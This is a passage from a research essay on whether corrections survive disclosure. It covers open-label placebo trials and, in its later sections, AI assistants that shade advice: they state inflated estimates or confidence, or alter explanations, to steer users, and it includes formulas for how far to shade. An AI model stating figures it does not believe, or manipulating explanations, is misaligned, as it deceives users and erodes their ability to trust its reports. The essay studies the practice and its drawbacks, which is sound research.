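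Fendel and colleagues suggest two reasons for that decline. Researchers may have published their successes before their disappointing results, and the early trials may have been weaker. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When the reviewers removed the trials at high risk of bias from the 2021 collection, its estimate fell from 0.72 to 0.49, almost exactly the current figure for patients. The early estimates were probably too high. The true effect may also be somewhat below 0.35, since most of the trials had fewer than 100 participants and one correction for unpublished studies lowers the average to 0.28.

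Open placebos improved self-reported outcomes but had no clear effect on objective ones, such as blood pressure, reaction time and the healing of small wounds. This split does not seem to be due only to differences between patients and healthy volunteers, because Spille and colleagues found it when they looked only at healthy people, with effects of 0.43 for self-reports and −0.02 for objective outcomes. Almost all of the objective measurements come from healthy volunteers (61, against five from patients), so whether open placebos change objective outcomes in sick people remains largely untested.

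### Open placebos against concealed ones

Nearly all of these trials compare an open placebo with no treatment or usual care, so they can show that an effect survives disclosure but not how much of it survives.

In *Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome*, Lembo and colleagues (2021) gave patients an open placebo, a double-blind placebo or no pills for six weeks. According to Medical Xpress (2021), about 70% of patients in both placebo groups improved by at least 50 points on the severity scale, compared with 54% of those without pills. About 30% of patients in both placebo groups improved by at least 150 points, compared with 12% of those without pills. By either measure, the open placebo was about as effective as the double-blind one.

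That figure is less precise than it looks. *Genomic Effects Associated With Response to Placebo Treatment in a Randomized Trial*, a later analysis of the same patients, reports that 242 people completed the trial, so each group had about 80 at most. With groups that small, chance alone could produce a 14-point gap between two equally good treatments. The pills had added only about 16 points, so the result is compatible with a true retained share of much less than half.

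The double-blind patients knew that their capsules might be placebos, because the trial included a small peppermint oil group to keep them unsure. The trial therefore compares disclosure with uncertainty rather than with a firm false belief. Kaptchuk and colleagues had already speculated that certainty about receiving the treatment under study might help more than a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. A doctor who lied outright might have produced a larger effect than either disclosure or uncertainty.

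*Can an Open-Label Placebo Be as Effective as a Deceptive Placebo?* (Druart, Longsworth and colleagues, 2020) describes a French team's comparison of a placebo cream disclosed as a placebo with the same cream presented as effective. Healthy volunteers held one hand in water at about 1°C until their pain passed 7 out of 10, which set the duration for their later tests. The experimenter then rubbed the inactive cream on the hand and forearm. One group watched a film about the history of hygiene and was told that the cream was effective against cold-related pain. The other group watched an 11-minute film about how placebos work and was told that the cream was a placebo. Everyone also did a test without cream.

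The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, so the researchers tested whether they could rule out a loss of 10 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, the largest they had decided in advance to tolerate. *If only they knew!* (2024) reports the outcome for 60 volunteers, fewer than half of the 126 originally planned. Average pain in the two groups differed by 0.7 millimetres, and the upper limit of the interval was 5.4, or 6.3 by a stricter calculation. Both limits are below 10, so the open cream met the criterion for non-inferiority.

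How reassuring this is depends on how much the deceptive cream helped. If it reduced pain by 20 millimetres, a loss of 6 would leave 70% of the effect. If it reduced pain by only 5, an open cream that did nothing could have passed the same test. The comparison with no cream should have shown how much the deceptive cream helped, but the effect of treatment varied with the order of the tests, and the researchers advise interpreting it cautiously.

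In *Lay perspectives of the open-label placebo rationale*, Locher, Buergler and colleagues (2021) describe their earlier heat-pain experiment, in which an open placebo cream given with a rationale lowered pain ratings and did not differ from a deceptive one. Later interviews showed that only six of ten people in the deceptive group believed they had received a painkilling cream. Some of the nudge experiments also failed to fully conceal the influence from participants.

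### Disclosure after the placebo has worked

A small laboratory experiment provides the clearest measurement of how much of a placebo effect remains after disclosure. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Expectation on Nondeceptive Placebo and Nocebo Effects*, fitted 72 women with a fake device that supposedly changed their sensitivity to pain. A coloured circle indicated whether the device was about to relieve pain, worsen it or do nothing. At first the experimenters secretly gave weaker shocks after the "relief" colour, so the device seemed to work. Then they made all the shocks equal. The women still rated shocks after the "relief" colour more than one point lower on a 0-to-10 scale than shocks after the neutral colour.

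Before a second round of equal shocks, the experimenters told three of the four groups that the device had been off and would stay off. They told one of these groups nothing more. They told another that earlier studies had found placebos can change pain even when people know about them, and the third that such effects vanish after disclosure. The table gives the reduction in pain ratings, and its last column compares each group's second-round result with that of the fourth group, the women who were not told the device was off.

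| What the women heard | Before | After | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.22 | 0.96 | 100% |
| The device was off | 1.18 | 0.33 | 34% |
| It was off, but placebos can still work | 1.45 | 0.81 | 84% |
| It was off, and the effect will vanish | 1.36 | 0.23 | 24% |

Plain disclosure removed about two thirds of the effect. Disclosure with encouragement removed much less, but that group also started with the largest effect, and adjusting for this lowers the share it kept to about 71%. All of these figures are rough because each group had only 18 women. Still, three groups were told the same fact, and what came with it made a large difference.

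The colour that signalled worse pain produced a similar pattern. It had raised pain ratings by a little over a point, a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm causes it. The effect disappeared among women who heard that it would, and persisted among those who heard that it could continue. In both directions, telling the women what to expect seems to have helped make it happen.

### Expectation, conditioning, hope and ritual

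This suggests that the placebo effect may require an expectation of relief, and that a false belief about the pill's contents is only one way to create it. Other evidence supports a role for expectation. Druart describes an experiment in which a real treatment was about half as effective when patients didn't know they were receiving it. In another, doctors prescribed the prostate drug finasteride to 107 men and warned only some of them about sexual side effects. Side effects appeared in 44% of the men who were warned and 15% of the others. The warning was true, and it still seems to have caused some of the symptoms it described.

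A second explanation is conditioning. Most people have taken many pills that helped, so their bodies may respond to a new one regardless of what they believe about it. This could explain why part of the effect remained in Wei's experiment after plain or discouraging disclosure, but it does not easily explain why encouragement made a difference.

Hope and ritual are harder to test. People who doubt that a sugar pill will work can still hope that it does. Most of Locher's interviewees believed that placebos need deception, but they often thought an open one was "worth a try". Spille and colleagues suggest that people with long illnesses may place more hope in a new treatment, which would fit the larger effect among patients. Fendel and colleagues also point to the routine of treatment. Trials lasted an average of 23.5 days with patients and 5.5 with healthy volunteers, so the patients had more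 time to get used to it. *Placebos as a Source of Agency* adds proposals from brain science, including predictive processing, the theory that the brain combines signals from the body with its own predictions. According to this theory, a well-learned prediction of relief could dull a symptom even in someone who consciously doubts the pill.

If placebos work mainly through expectation, they should help less when nobody gives the patient a reason to expect a benefit. Fendel's average effects were 0.38 with persuasive scripts and 0.11 with plain ones, which is consistent with this, but only eight comparisons used plain scripts and the difference was not statistically significant. *The roles of expectation, comparator, administration route, and population* (Buergler, Sezer and colleagues, 2023) also found that positive expectations matter.

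Schaefer, Sahin and Berstecher (2018), in *Why do open-label placebos work?*, tested the four-point briefing directly and got a different result. They randomly assigned 46 people with hay fever and similar allergies to take open placebos or no pills for two weeks, and gave the briefing to half of each group. On a seven-point symptom scale, people who took pills improved by 0.79 with the briefing and 0.43 without it. People without pills improved by 0.28 with the briefing and got worse by 0.15 without it. So the pills produced about half a point more improvement than no pills, with or without the briefing. The briefing itself may have improved symptoms by about 0.4 points even in people who took no pills, but that difference could easily be chance in groups of 9 to 13.

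A plain script probably doesn't remove expectations altogether, because many people have already heard that placebos can work. Schaefer's participants also knew they had joined a study of "psychophysical interactions" in the treatment of allergies. These tests therefore compare stronger expectations with weaker ones, and only Wei's experiment tried to lower expectations.

### Do patients report what the researchers want?

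Participants in an open-label trial know which group they are in and what the researchers hope to find. After a kind doctor has spent 15 minutes explaining the power of placebos to them, patients may report more relief than they feel. Those who hoped for treatment and got none may report less than they feel. Either tendency would produce an effect on questionnaires but not on blood pressure, which is what the reviews found.

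The standard tool for rating clinical trials treats participants' knowledge of their treatment as a serious flaw. Fendel and colleagues, like earlier reviewers, relaxed this rule because it would have put every trial at high risk of bias. Even so, they rated only two of the 60 trials as low risk. They argue that knowing about the treatment is part of how an open placebo works, so researchers can't separate that knowledge from the effect. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the trials, but it also means that researchers can't use them to fully distinguish relief from reports of relief.

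Kaptchuk and colleagues asked the untreated patients whether they were disappointed, and 29 of the 38 who replied said they were not. But patients who were being polite about their symptoms might have been polite about this too. Better evidence comes from trials that gave the comparison group the same pill or spray with a technical cover story, so that nobody went without. If disappointment had inflated the results, the effect should have been smaller in these trials, but in Fendel's review it was larger, at 0.50 against 0.29 in trials where the comparison group received nothing. However, only seven comparisons used a cover story, and a cover story doesn't stop people in the open group from telling researchers what they want to hear.

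In a 2022 trial by Nurko and colleagues, reported in Contemporary Pediatrics, children and teenagers with abdominal pain could take a real drug, hyoscyamine, when they needed it. They took an average of 2.0 hyoscyamine pills while on the open placebo and 3.8 during the control period. This behaviour is harder to fake than a rating, because a child still in pain would have had a good reason to take the drug. However, the children knew which period they were in, and some may have taken less hyoscyamine while on the placebo because they felt they had already taken a pill.

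*Open-label placebos reduce weight in obesity* (Schaefer, Kühnel and Enge, 2024) reports that open-label placebos helped people who were trying to lose weight through diet and exercise. Body weight is measured rather than self-reported, so participants couldn't have exaggerated their improvement out of politeness. But the trial had only 57 participants, and taking a pill twice a day might have helped by reminding them of their diet.

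In *Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine*, Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found that after three months, patients on open placebos had no fewer headache days than patients on their usual treatment, but reported less disability, a better quality of life and more overall improvement. A critic would say that the placebo changed only the vaguer answers, while a defender would say that it helped patients cope better with the same number of headaches, which is a worthwhile benefit.

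Concealed placebos have the same weakness to some extent. Fendel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of deceptive placebos that found an effect of 0.26 on patient-reported outcomes and a smaller but still statistically significant effect of 0.13 on observer-rated ones. Patients in both placebo groups of Lembo's trial could therefore have overstated their improvement out of politeness, inflating both groups' results relative to the group without pills. This would partly explain why the two placebo groups looked equally good.

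### From symptoms to judgments

Open placebos have not shown a reliable effect on objective outcomes, which are a closer comparison for corrections to someone's judgment than how patients feel. Feeling better is the purpose of treating a painful bowel, but a correction is meant to make a judgment more accurate. A correction has failed if a homeowner feels well advised but still expects a 20-week renovation to take 10.

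Placebos also work differently from shaded advice. Expecting relief can help bring it about, so a doctor who says "this may help" makes relief a little more likely. But the renovation will not take longer just because its owner expects it to. Once an assistant admits that it raised an estimate from 20 weeks to 36, the user has no reason to keep believing the higher figure. The placebos that kept much of their effect after disclosure in some trials are therefore a poor guide to how much of its effect shaded advice would keep.

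Beliefs about one's own abilities fall somewhere in between. A student who expects to fail may stop revising and fail as a result. An assistant could encourage the student and openly say that it is doing so because discouraged students tend to give up. If the student then revises more, the disclosed correction could work much as an open placebo does. It should be judged by the student's exam result, since a student who gains confidence but still fails has benefited little.

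In Wei's experiment, the women who learned only that the device was off lost most of the effect, while those who also heard a reason to expect relief kept most of it. An assistant that announces a correction should likewise give the user a reason to keep the corrected belief. For a factual judgment, that reason has to be evidence, such as how long similar renovations took.

Placebo research also suggests a drawback to disclosing only a general policy. Druart discusses a proposal by the ethicist Marco Annoni, under which patients would agree in advance to receive some placebos without knowing when. For example, one or two of the ten pills in a box of opioids might be placebos, to reduce the total dose. But telling patients this could lower their expectations of every pill and make them less willing to take the real ones. Likewise, users who know that an assistant sometimes inflates its estimates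 may start to discount the estimates it hasn't inflated.

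## Advice shaded to offset a user's bias

An assistant shades its advice when it states a higher or lower number than it believes. In the renovation example, it said 36 weeks instead of 20. How much it should shade the number depends on how much weight the user gives to advice.

### How far to shade

Suppose the organiser of a village fair expects 100 visitors and asks an AI assistant, which estimates 200. She has run the fair before, so her own guess is worth something. If the best combination of the two estimates gives the assistant's a weight of 0.8, she should plan for 180. But she gives it a weight of only 0.4, close to the average in research on advice-taking, so she plans for 140.

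Let m be the user's first guess, s the number the assistant states and w the weight the user gives to it. The user ends up at

final estimate = m + w(s − m)

To bring the user to a target r, the assistant sets this equal to r and solves for s:

s = m + (r − m)/w

For the organiser, s is 100 + 80/0.4, or 300. She moves 40% of the way from 100 to 300 and arrives at 180. If she gave advice its proper weight of 0.8, s would be 200, the assistant's real estimate, and the assistant would not need to shade its advice.

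Liu and Sinchaisri reach the same result by another route. The user in their model combines a first guess with the advice according to how precise each one seems. Let k be the perceived precision of the advice relative to the guess. A user who consults nobody else ends up at (m + ks)/(1 + k), so the weight w is k/(1 + k). The adviser's best message is then

s = r + (r − m)/k

The two formulas are equal because 1/w = 1 + 1/k. A weight of 0.4 corresponds to a k of 2/3, and 180 + 80/(2/3) is again 300. Liu and Sinchaisri call the second term a correction for the user's prior. In their model, it completely cancels the influence of the first guess if the adviser knows the guess and the weight.

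Operations researchers have studied a similar problem with algorithms that advise human operators. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, point out that most such algorithms assume people will carry out every recommendation. When an algorithm allows for partial compliance, the best recommendation may differ from the best action.

An adviser could also shade less than the formula requires. Liu and Sinchaisri consider an adviser who faces a penalty for departing from a reference number and therefore chooses a number between that one and the fully shaded one. They have practical reasons for the penalty in mind, but it could equally reflect a reluctance to mislead. An assistant that shaded halfway would tell the organiser 250, and she would plan for 160.

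### The assistant has to know the weight

The formula divides by w, so a wrong guess about the user's weight can do more harm than the original bias. If the organiser's weight is actually 0.65, stating 300 moves her to 230, which is 50 too high. Stating the plain estimate of 200 would have moved her to 165, which is 15 too low. Stating 300 brings her closer to 180 than stating 200 does only if her weight is below about 0.53.

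Liu and Sinchaisri's own experiment shows that this weight is hard to estimate. As part of a university course, 69 people forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, then saw advice and revised their forecasts. For advice from an "enterprise AI", the researchers estimated a weight of 0.65 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.79) when they pooled all the rounds, but 0.38 when they averaged person by person. Rounds in which the forecast and the advice were far apart have more influence on the pooled estimate, so it may be higher because people moved proportionally further in those rounds.

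For the fair organiser, the assistant would have to state 311 if the weight were 0.38, and 223 if it were 0.65. The interval around the pooled figure alone allows statements from 201, which is hardly shaded, to 290.

The same experiment tested one kind of shaded advice. In some rounds, participants also saw a recommendation from a "personal AI", and the researchers set the enterprise AI's number to offset the personal AI's error. If the personal AI was 50 too high, the enterprise AI was 50 too low. Participants' final forecasts missed by 24.9 on average with the offsetting advice and by 30.3 with unadjusted advice. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse. The policy also ignored participants' first guesses, which an adviser should offset too according to the formula, and the researchers could apply it only because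 they knew the right answers. They told nobody about the adjustment, so the experiment did not test how much of any benefit would remain after disclosure.

### What a user can do with the disclosure

Suppose the assistant now tells the organiser that its actual estimate is 200, and that it said 300 because people tend to move only partway towards advice. The target is still 180, and the table shows where she could end up.

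| What the organiser hears and does | Number she uses | Weight | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears 200, with no shading | 200 | 0.4 | 140 |
| Hears 300 and doesn't know about the shading | 300 | 0.4 | 180 |
| Hears 300 and subtracts the 100 | 200 | 0.4 | 140 |
| Hears 300, trusts advice more, subtracts nothing | 300 | 0.8 | 260 |
| Hears 300, trusts advice more, subtracts the 100 | 200 | 0.8 | 180 |

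In the third row, she decodes the message and ends up at 140. The baseline, plain advice, also took her to 140, so the share retained is zero. If she subtracts only half of the added 100, she ends up at 160 and the share is 50%. As long as the weight she gives the advice stays the same, the share retained equals the fraction of the shading she fails to remove. Experiments therefore have to measure how completely people discount a bias they know about.

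The fourth row is the worst outcome. The organiser accepts that people underuse advice and raises her weight to the proper 0.8, but leaves the 300 as it is. She ends up 80 too high, whereas plain advice would have left her 40 too low. The share retained is 300%, which is a sign of failure for a correction that has a target.

In the last row she reaches the right answer, 180, but she would also have reached it without the shading if the assistant had said 200 and explained that people underuse advice. So once the assistant has fully disclosed the shading and the user understands it, the shading is useless or harmful, and any benefit comes from the explanation.

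Decoding can also distort advice that the assistant has not shaded. Suppose that next year the assistant again believes 200 and this time says 200. An organiser who expects it to add 100 will take this to mean 100 and keep her own guess. Even without trying to correct her bias, the assistant would have to say 300 to convey 200. Liu and Sinchaisri's model omits this problem because its user takes every number at face value.

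### Disclosures that leave out the size

A developer might prefer a vaguer disclosure, such as a notice that the assistant may adjust its estimates to offset common biases. The organiser would then have no exact figure to subtract, so it might seem that more of the correction would remain.

A model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggests otherwise. A user who knows that advice is slanted, but not by how much, subtracts the slant they expect and gives the remainder a weight of

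σu² / (σu² + σa² + σβ²)

The three terms are variances. The first measures the user's uncertainty about their own guess, the second measures the random error they expect in the advice, and the third measures their uncertainty about the size of the slant. If they know the size exactly, the third term is zero and they give the advice its usual weight, but any doubt about the size lowers that weight.

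If the first two terms are 4 and 6, the organiser gives the advice her usual weight of 0.4. If the vague notice adds a third term of 10, that weight drops to 4/20, or 0.2. If she also guesses the average adjustment correctly and subtracts 100 from the 300, she moves a fifth of the way from 100 to 200 and plans for 120. That is worse than the 140 she would have reached with plain advice, and the share retained is −50%. Even if she subtracts nothing, the lower weight takes her only to 140.

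For a user who reasons like this, a vague disclosure is worse than a complete one, because it cancels the benefit of the shading and also makes the honest estimate less useful. Real users may reason less carefully, though, and the shading would still work on those who missed the notice.

### Shading confidence

Many AI systems give an answer with a confidence level, such as "San Francisco, 70%". An assistant can shade the percentage without changing the answer. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether this would help people decide.

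The experiments used four tasks with two possible answers per question: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and whether a person's income was high or low. Participants placed a marker on a sliding scale to show their answer and how sure they were. They then saw the AI's position on the same scale and could move their own marker. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

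The researchers used 246 people's responses to build a two-stage model of how users treat advice. The first stage predicts whether a person will react, and the second predicts how far someone who reacts will move. People reacted on 35% to 56% of questions, depending on the task. The researchers then searched for the change in stated confidence that would make the model's simulated users most accurate.

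The adjustment takes the log-odds of the AI's confidence (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), multiplies it by one number, α, and adds another, β. If α and β are both 1, a real confidence of 60% becomes 80% and a real 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer never changes, but with these values even advice that is barely better than a coin toss is shown with at least 73% confidence. The version the researchers fitted also had a large jump at the bottom of the scale, apparently because people ignored advice given with low confidence.

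The researchers tested inflated confidence on new participants, 50 per task, and randomly assigned each person to real or inflated confidence. Final accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks in the United States. In a British sample, inflated confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities, or 5.2 overall. The combined gain across both countries was statistically significant, although each task had only about 25 people in each group. Participants had also been told that the advice was about 80% accurate, when it was right about 90% of the time on paintings and 87% on cities, so some of the inflation may have made up for that understatement.

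Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the inflated confidence as a possible nudge. They concede that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user" and say the method is not suitable for practical use. They did not test a disclosed version or study whether users adapt over time. In principle, users could decode a disclosed adjustment here too. If they knew α and β, they could subtract β from the stated log-odds and divide by α to recover the real confidence. Few people would do this in their heads, but an interface that fully disclosed the adjustment would show both percentages.

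In a later study, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) adjusted the probabilities their system states to offset the way people perceive them. They used prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the values they used, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% feels like about 17%, so their system states roughly 90% when it means 80%.

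In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw predictions of whether borrowers would repay. Decisions followed the shaded forecasts more closely than they followed accurate ones, while participants' stated trust stayed about the same. However, the researchers used a correlation to measure how closely decisions followed forecasts. Shading pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%, and this wider spread can raise the correlation even if people respond to each percentage point exactly as before, so the result does not establish that the decisions were better. Nizri and colleagues do not describe telling participants about the adjustment.

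An assistant can also alter the explanations it gives. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied AI systems that show how much each feature of a case, such as a person's age or occupation, contributed to the prediction. They trained a model of how people respond to these explanations, then changed the explanations to steer people towards a chosen decision. Changes made for a benign purpose improved people's decisions on most tasks, while changes made for a hostile purpose made their decisions less fair, for instance to women or to Black defendants. In both cases, people generally didn't notice anything unusual about the explanations.

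Users could not recover the original explanation by simple subtraction, because many of its numbers have been altered. To fully disclose the change, the assistant would have to show the original explanation, and users would then have no reason to consult the altered one.

### Telling users that an AI is overconfident

Users in these studies were not told about the shading. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest test of disclosure, and reports two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. Its average stated confidence was 60% for a third of the participants (underconfident), 70% for another third (well calibrated) and 80% for the rest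 (overconfident).

In the first experiment, participants did ten practice questions without feedback. In the second, they first read a statement about the AI. The statement about the overconfident AI said that its certainty exceeds its accuracy, and gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box confirming they understood. They also learned after each practice question whether their final answer was correct, and at the end of the practice how accurate they and the AI had been. In both experiments, participants then answered 30 more questions without feedback.

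The table gives the results for those 30 questions. The last column shows how much the AI's advice improved participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| AI's stated confidence | Statement and feedback? | Noticed the miscalibration | Adopted the AI's advice | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high (80%) | No | 26% | 69.6% | 7.2 |
| Too high (80%) | Yes | 74% | 46.1% | 8.0 |
| Accurate (70%) | No | | 57.0% | 11.9 |
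| Accurate (70%) | Yes | | 58.8% | 12.5 |
| Too low (60%) | No | 29% | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| Too low (60%) | Yes | 76% | 44.9% | 7.0 |

Without the statement, most people took the overconfident AI's percentages at face value. People adopted its advice about 13 percentage points more often than others adopted the calibrated AI's advice. With the statement and feedback, people adopted the overconfident AI's advice about 13 points less often than others adopted the calibrated AI's. Measured by adoption, the share retained is about −100%, meaning that disclosure reversed the effect of the inflated confidence. This figure is rough because it compares two separate experiments and groups of 42.

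One possible reason is that people subtracted too much from the AI's stated confidence. Its confidence was only 10 points too high, but the example in the statement had a gap of 20. Anyone who applied the example literally would have read the AI's average of 80% as 60%, which is what the underconfident AI stated. People adopted the underconfident AI's advice about as rarely.

The underconfident AI provides a check on this explanation. Its users read an example of an AI that claims 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time. If they had adjusted its stated confidence in the same way, they would have read 60% as 80% and followed its advice much more often. Adoption rose only from 40.5% to 44.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

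Loss of trust fits both results better. Participants' trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 when they learned that it was overconfident, and from 5.0 to 4.4 when they learned that it was underconfident. The calibrated AI was equally accurate but lost hardly any trust in the second experiment. Learning that the AI misjudged its own reliability seems to have made people also doubt its answers. An assistant that admits to inflating its confidence could therefore lose more influence than the inflation gained.

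There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to corrective shading. First, participants received the statement and the feedback together, so we can't tell which changed their behaviour. The feedback may have mattered a lot to users of the overconfident AI, who could see it make mistakes while sounding sure. Second, the statement described a defect rather than an adjustment made for the users' good, and people reasonably trust a defective adviser less. They might react differently to an assistant that said it had raised its figure because most people underuse good advice. Li and colleagues suggest that adjustments could be well-meant and ask whether regulators should allow them, but they did not test one.

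### Why inflated confidence helped in one study and harmed in the other

Vodrahalli and colleagues found that AI overconfidence made users more accurate, while Li and colleagues found that it reduced the benefit of advice by about 5 points. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, offer a model that explains much of the difference. It distinguishes between a user's ability to tell good advice from bad and their general readiness to accept advice. Inflated confidence mainly raises readiness, which helps when the AI is more accurate than the user. When the two are about equally accurate, users do best with no general tendency to accept or reject advice.

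The table applies this reasoning to both studies. The last column gives the share of cases in which the AI was right, counting only those in which either the person or the AI was right but not both. The calculation assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently.

| Task | People alone | AI | AI right when only one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 64% | 90% | 84% |
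| Cities (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 71% | 87% | 74% |
| Income (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 70% | 78% | 60% |
| Sarcasm (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 73% | 78% | 57% |
| Cities (Li and colleagues) | 65% | 70% | 56% |

Someone who defers to the AI more often on paintings gains about five correct answers for each one lost. In Li's experiment the gains and losses are nearly equal, so even a well-chosen increase in the AI's stated confidence could have helped only a little. The ranking also fits Vodrahalli and colleagues' finding that inflating confidence helped more on paintings and cities than on the other two tasks. If people and the AI tend to fail on the same questions, the true percentages in the last column would be somewhat higher, but their order should be similar.

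This does not fully explain the harm. At 56%, following the AI more often should still have been slightly better than neutral. But Li's participants with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice more often than those with the calibrated one (41% against 28% on the paper's measure), while they rejected correct advice just as often (73% in both groups). Low percentages from the calibrated AI may have made people more careful, and the extra 10 points may have removed that effect. Vodrahalli's method also hides low confidence, but on paintings and cities the AI was wrong so rarely that this did little harm. Vodrahalli and colleagues also fitted the inflation to data on how people respond, whereas Li and colleagues raised the average by a fixed amount.

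Berger and colleagues also provide evidence that people often need correction. Across ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, people who disagreed with an AI that was right switched to its answer only 34% of the time. The right correction depended on the task, however. People who judged whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have done better by accepting more advice. People who classified book reviews were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. They needed to get better at telling when the AI was right, and a higher confidence figure would not have taught them that.

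Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. This method involves no shading and doesn't depend on concealing anything. It was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4 points on average. But it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so it suits a hospital better than someone chatting alone with an assistant.

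### Users who discover the shading for themselves

An assistant might lose the benefit of shading its advice even if it never disclosed the shading. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch an AI judge which colour of dot was most common in a brief animation. Participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and had to say whether it was right. The dots were evenly split between colours, so the confidence figure was the only clue. The AI was overconfident for some participants and underconfident for others, and nobody told them this.

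People quickly learned to adjust for an overconfident or underconfident AI. Over 50 rounds with immediate feedback, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. Both groups ended up as accurate as people whose AI was well calibrated. A reversed scale, on which high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who faced it never properly learned it.

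Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that multiplies the AI's stated log-odds by one number and adds another. Vodrahalli's inflation has the same form, so people learned the kind of adjustment that would undo it. Someone who used such an assistant every day and saw the outcomes could learn to adjust for its inflated confidence without any disclosure. The assistant's confidence figures would then still be overstated but would no longer correct the user's bias.

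The experiment made learning easy. Participants got immediate feedback, saw confidence levels that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and had no opinion of their own to defend. A commuter who gets a travel-time estimate every morning is in a similar position. The fair organiser sees one outcome a year, and a homeowner may renovate a kitchen only once, so undisclosed shading could work on them for a long time. They also have the fewest chances to notice if the assistant is using the wrong weight and overcorrecting.

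*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers drifted towards the confidence an AI stated, and stayed there after the AI was gone. Feedback on whether answers were correct weakened the effect. An assistant that exaggerated its certainty to get users to accept good advice could therefore leave them too sure of their own judgment, and so less inclined to take advice next time.

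## What people do when they are warned of a bias

When an assistant tells a user that it has adjusted an estimate because the user is biased, the user may discount the estimate, try to correct their own judgment, or do both. Psychologists have measured how much people discount advice when advisers admit to a conflict of interest that gives them a reason to exaggerate. These advisers are not offering a correction, but their listeners must also work out how much to discount.

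### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) concluded in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in full. In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each one for about ten seconds, and earned more for closer guesses. The advisers examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others, who were split into two groups, earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of those groups, the advice had a bold note under it disclosing this.

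| What the adviser earned money for | Adviser's private estimate | Advice | Estimator's guess | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses (disclosed) | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses (not disclosed) | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses (disclosed) | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure did not lower guesses, because the advisers exaggerated more when they knew the estimator would read the note. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examine two motives for this in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice further because they expect listeners to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

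We can separate the estimators' own reaction from this extra exaggeration by measuring how much of the inflation reached their guesses. Without disclosure, conflicted advisers stated $3.68 more than unconflicted ones and estimators guessed $2.60 more, or 71% of the inflation. With disclosure, advisers stated $7.68 more and estimators guessed $3.93 more, or 51%. If the advice had stayed the same, disclosure would have left about 72% of the inflation's effect on the guesses. This figure is rough because the increase in discounting was not statistically significant and people may discount very high advice more even without a disclosure.

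A second experiment, with 261 people and house prices, made the disclosure harder to miss. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and the adviser had to write the disclosure out by hand. Estimators guessed about $26,000 below the advice when they knew about the conflict and $11,000 below it when they did not, and this time the difference was significant. About half of the inflation in the advice still carried over into the estimates, compared with roughly 60% without disclosure. Estimators who read the disclosure earned 87 cents per house, compared with $1.37 for those who did not.

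If the fair organiser discounted advice as these estimators did, a disclosed shading would keep roughly 70% to 85% of its effect. She would plan for about 170 visitors, compared with 140 after plain advice and a target of 180.

However, the average guess can be accurate even when individual guesses are not. In the coin experiment, estimators with honest advice guessed about $4 too low on average, so inflated advice happened to push guesses in the right direction. Estimators who received inflated advice with disclosure had an average guess within two cents of the true average of $18.16. But their individual errors were the largest of the three groups, probably because some people discounted the advice heavily and others hardly at all. A disclosed correction from an AI assistant could likewise look successful when judged by users' average estimate, while leaving most users further from the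 truth than before.

### Would users discount an assistant's shading more?

The estimators learned why their adviser might exaggerate but not by how much, so they could not correct for the exaggeration as precisely as a user who knows the size of the shading.

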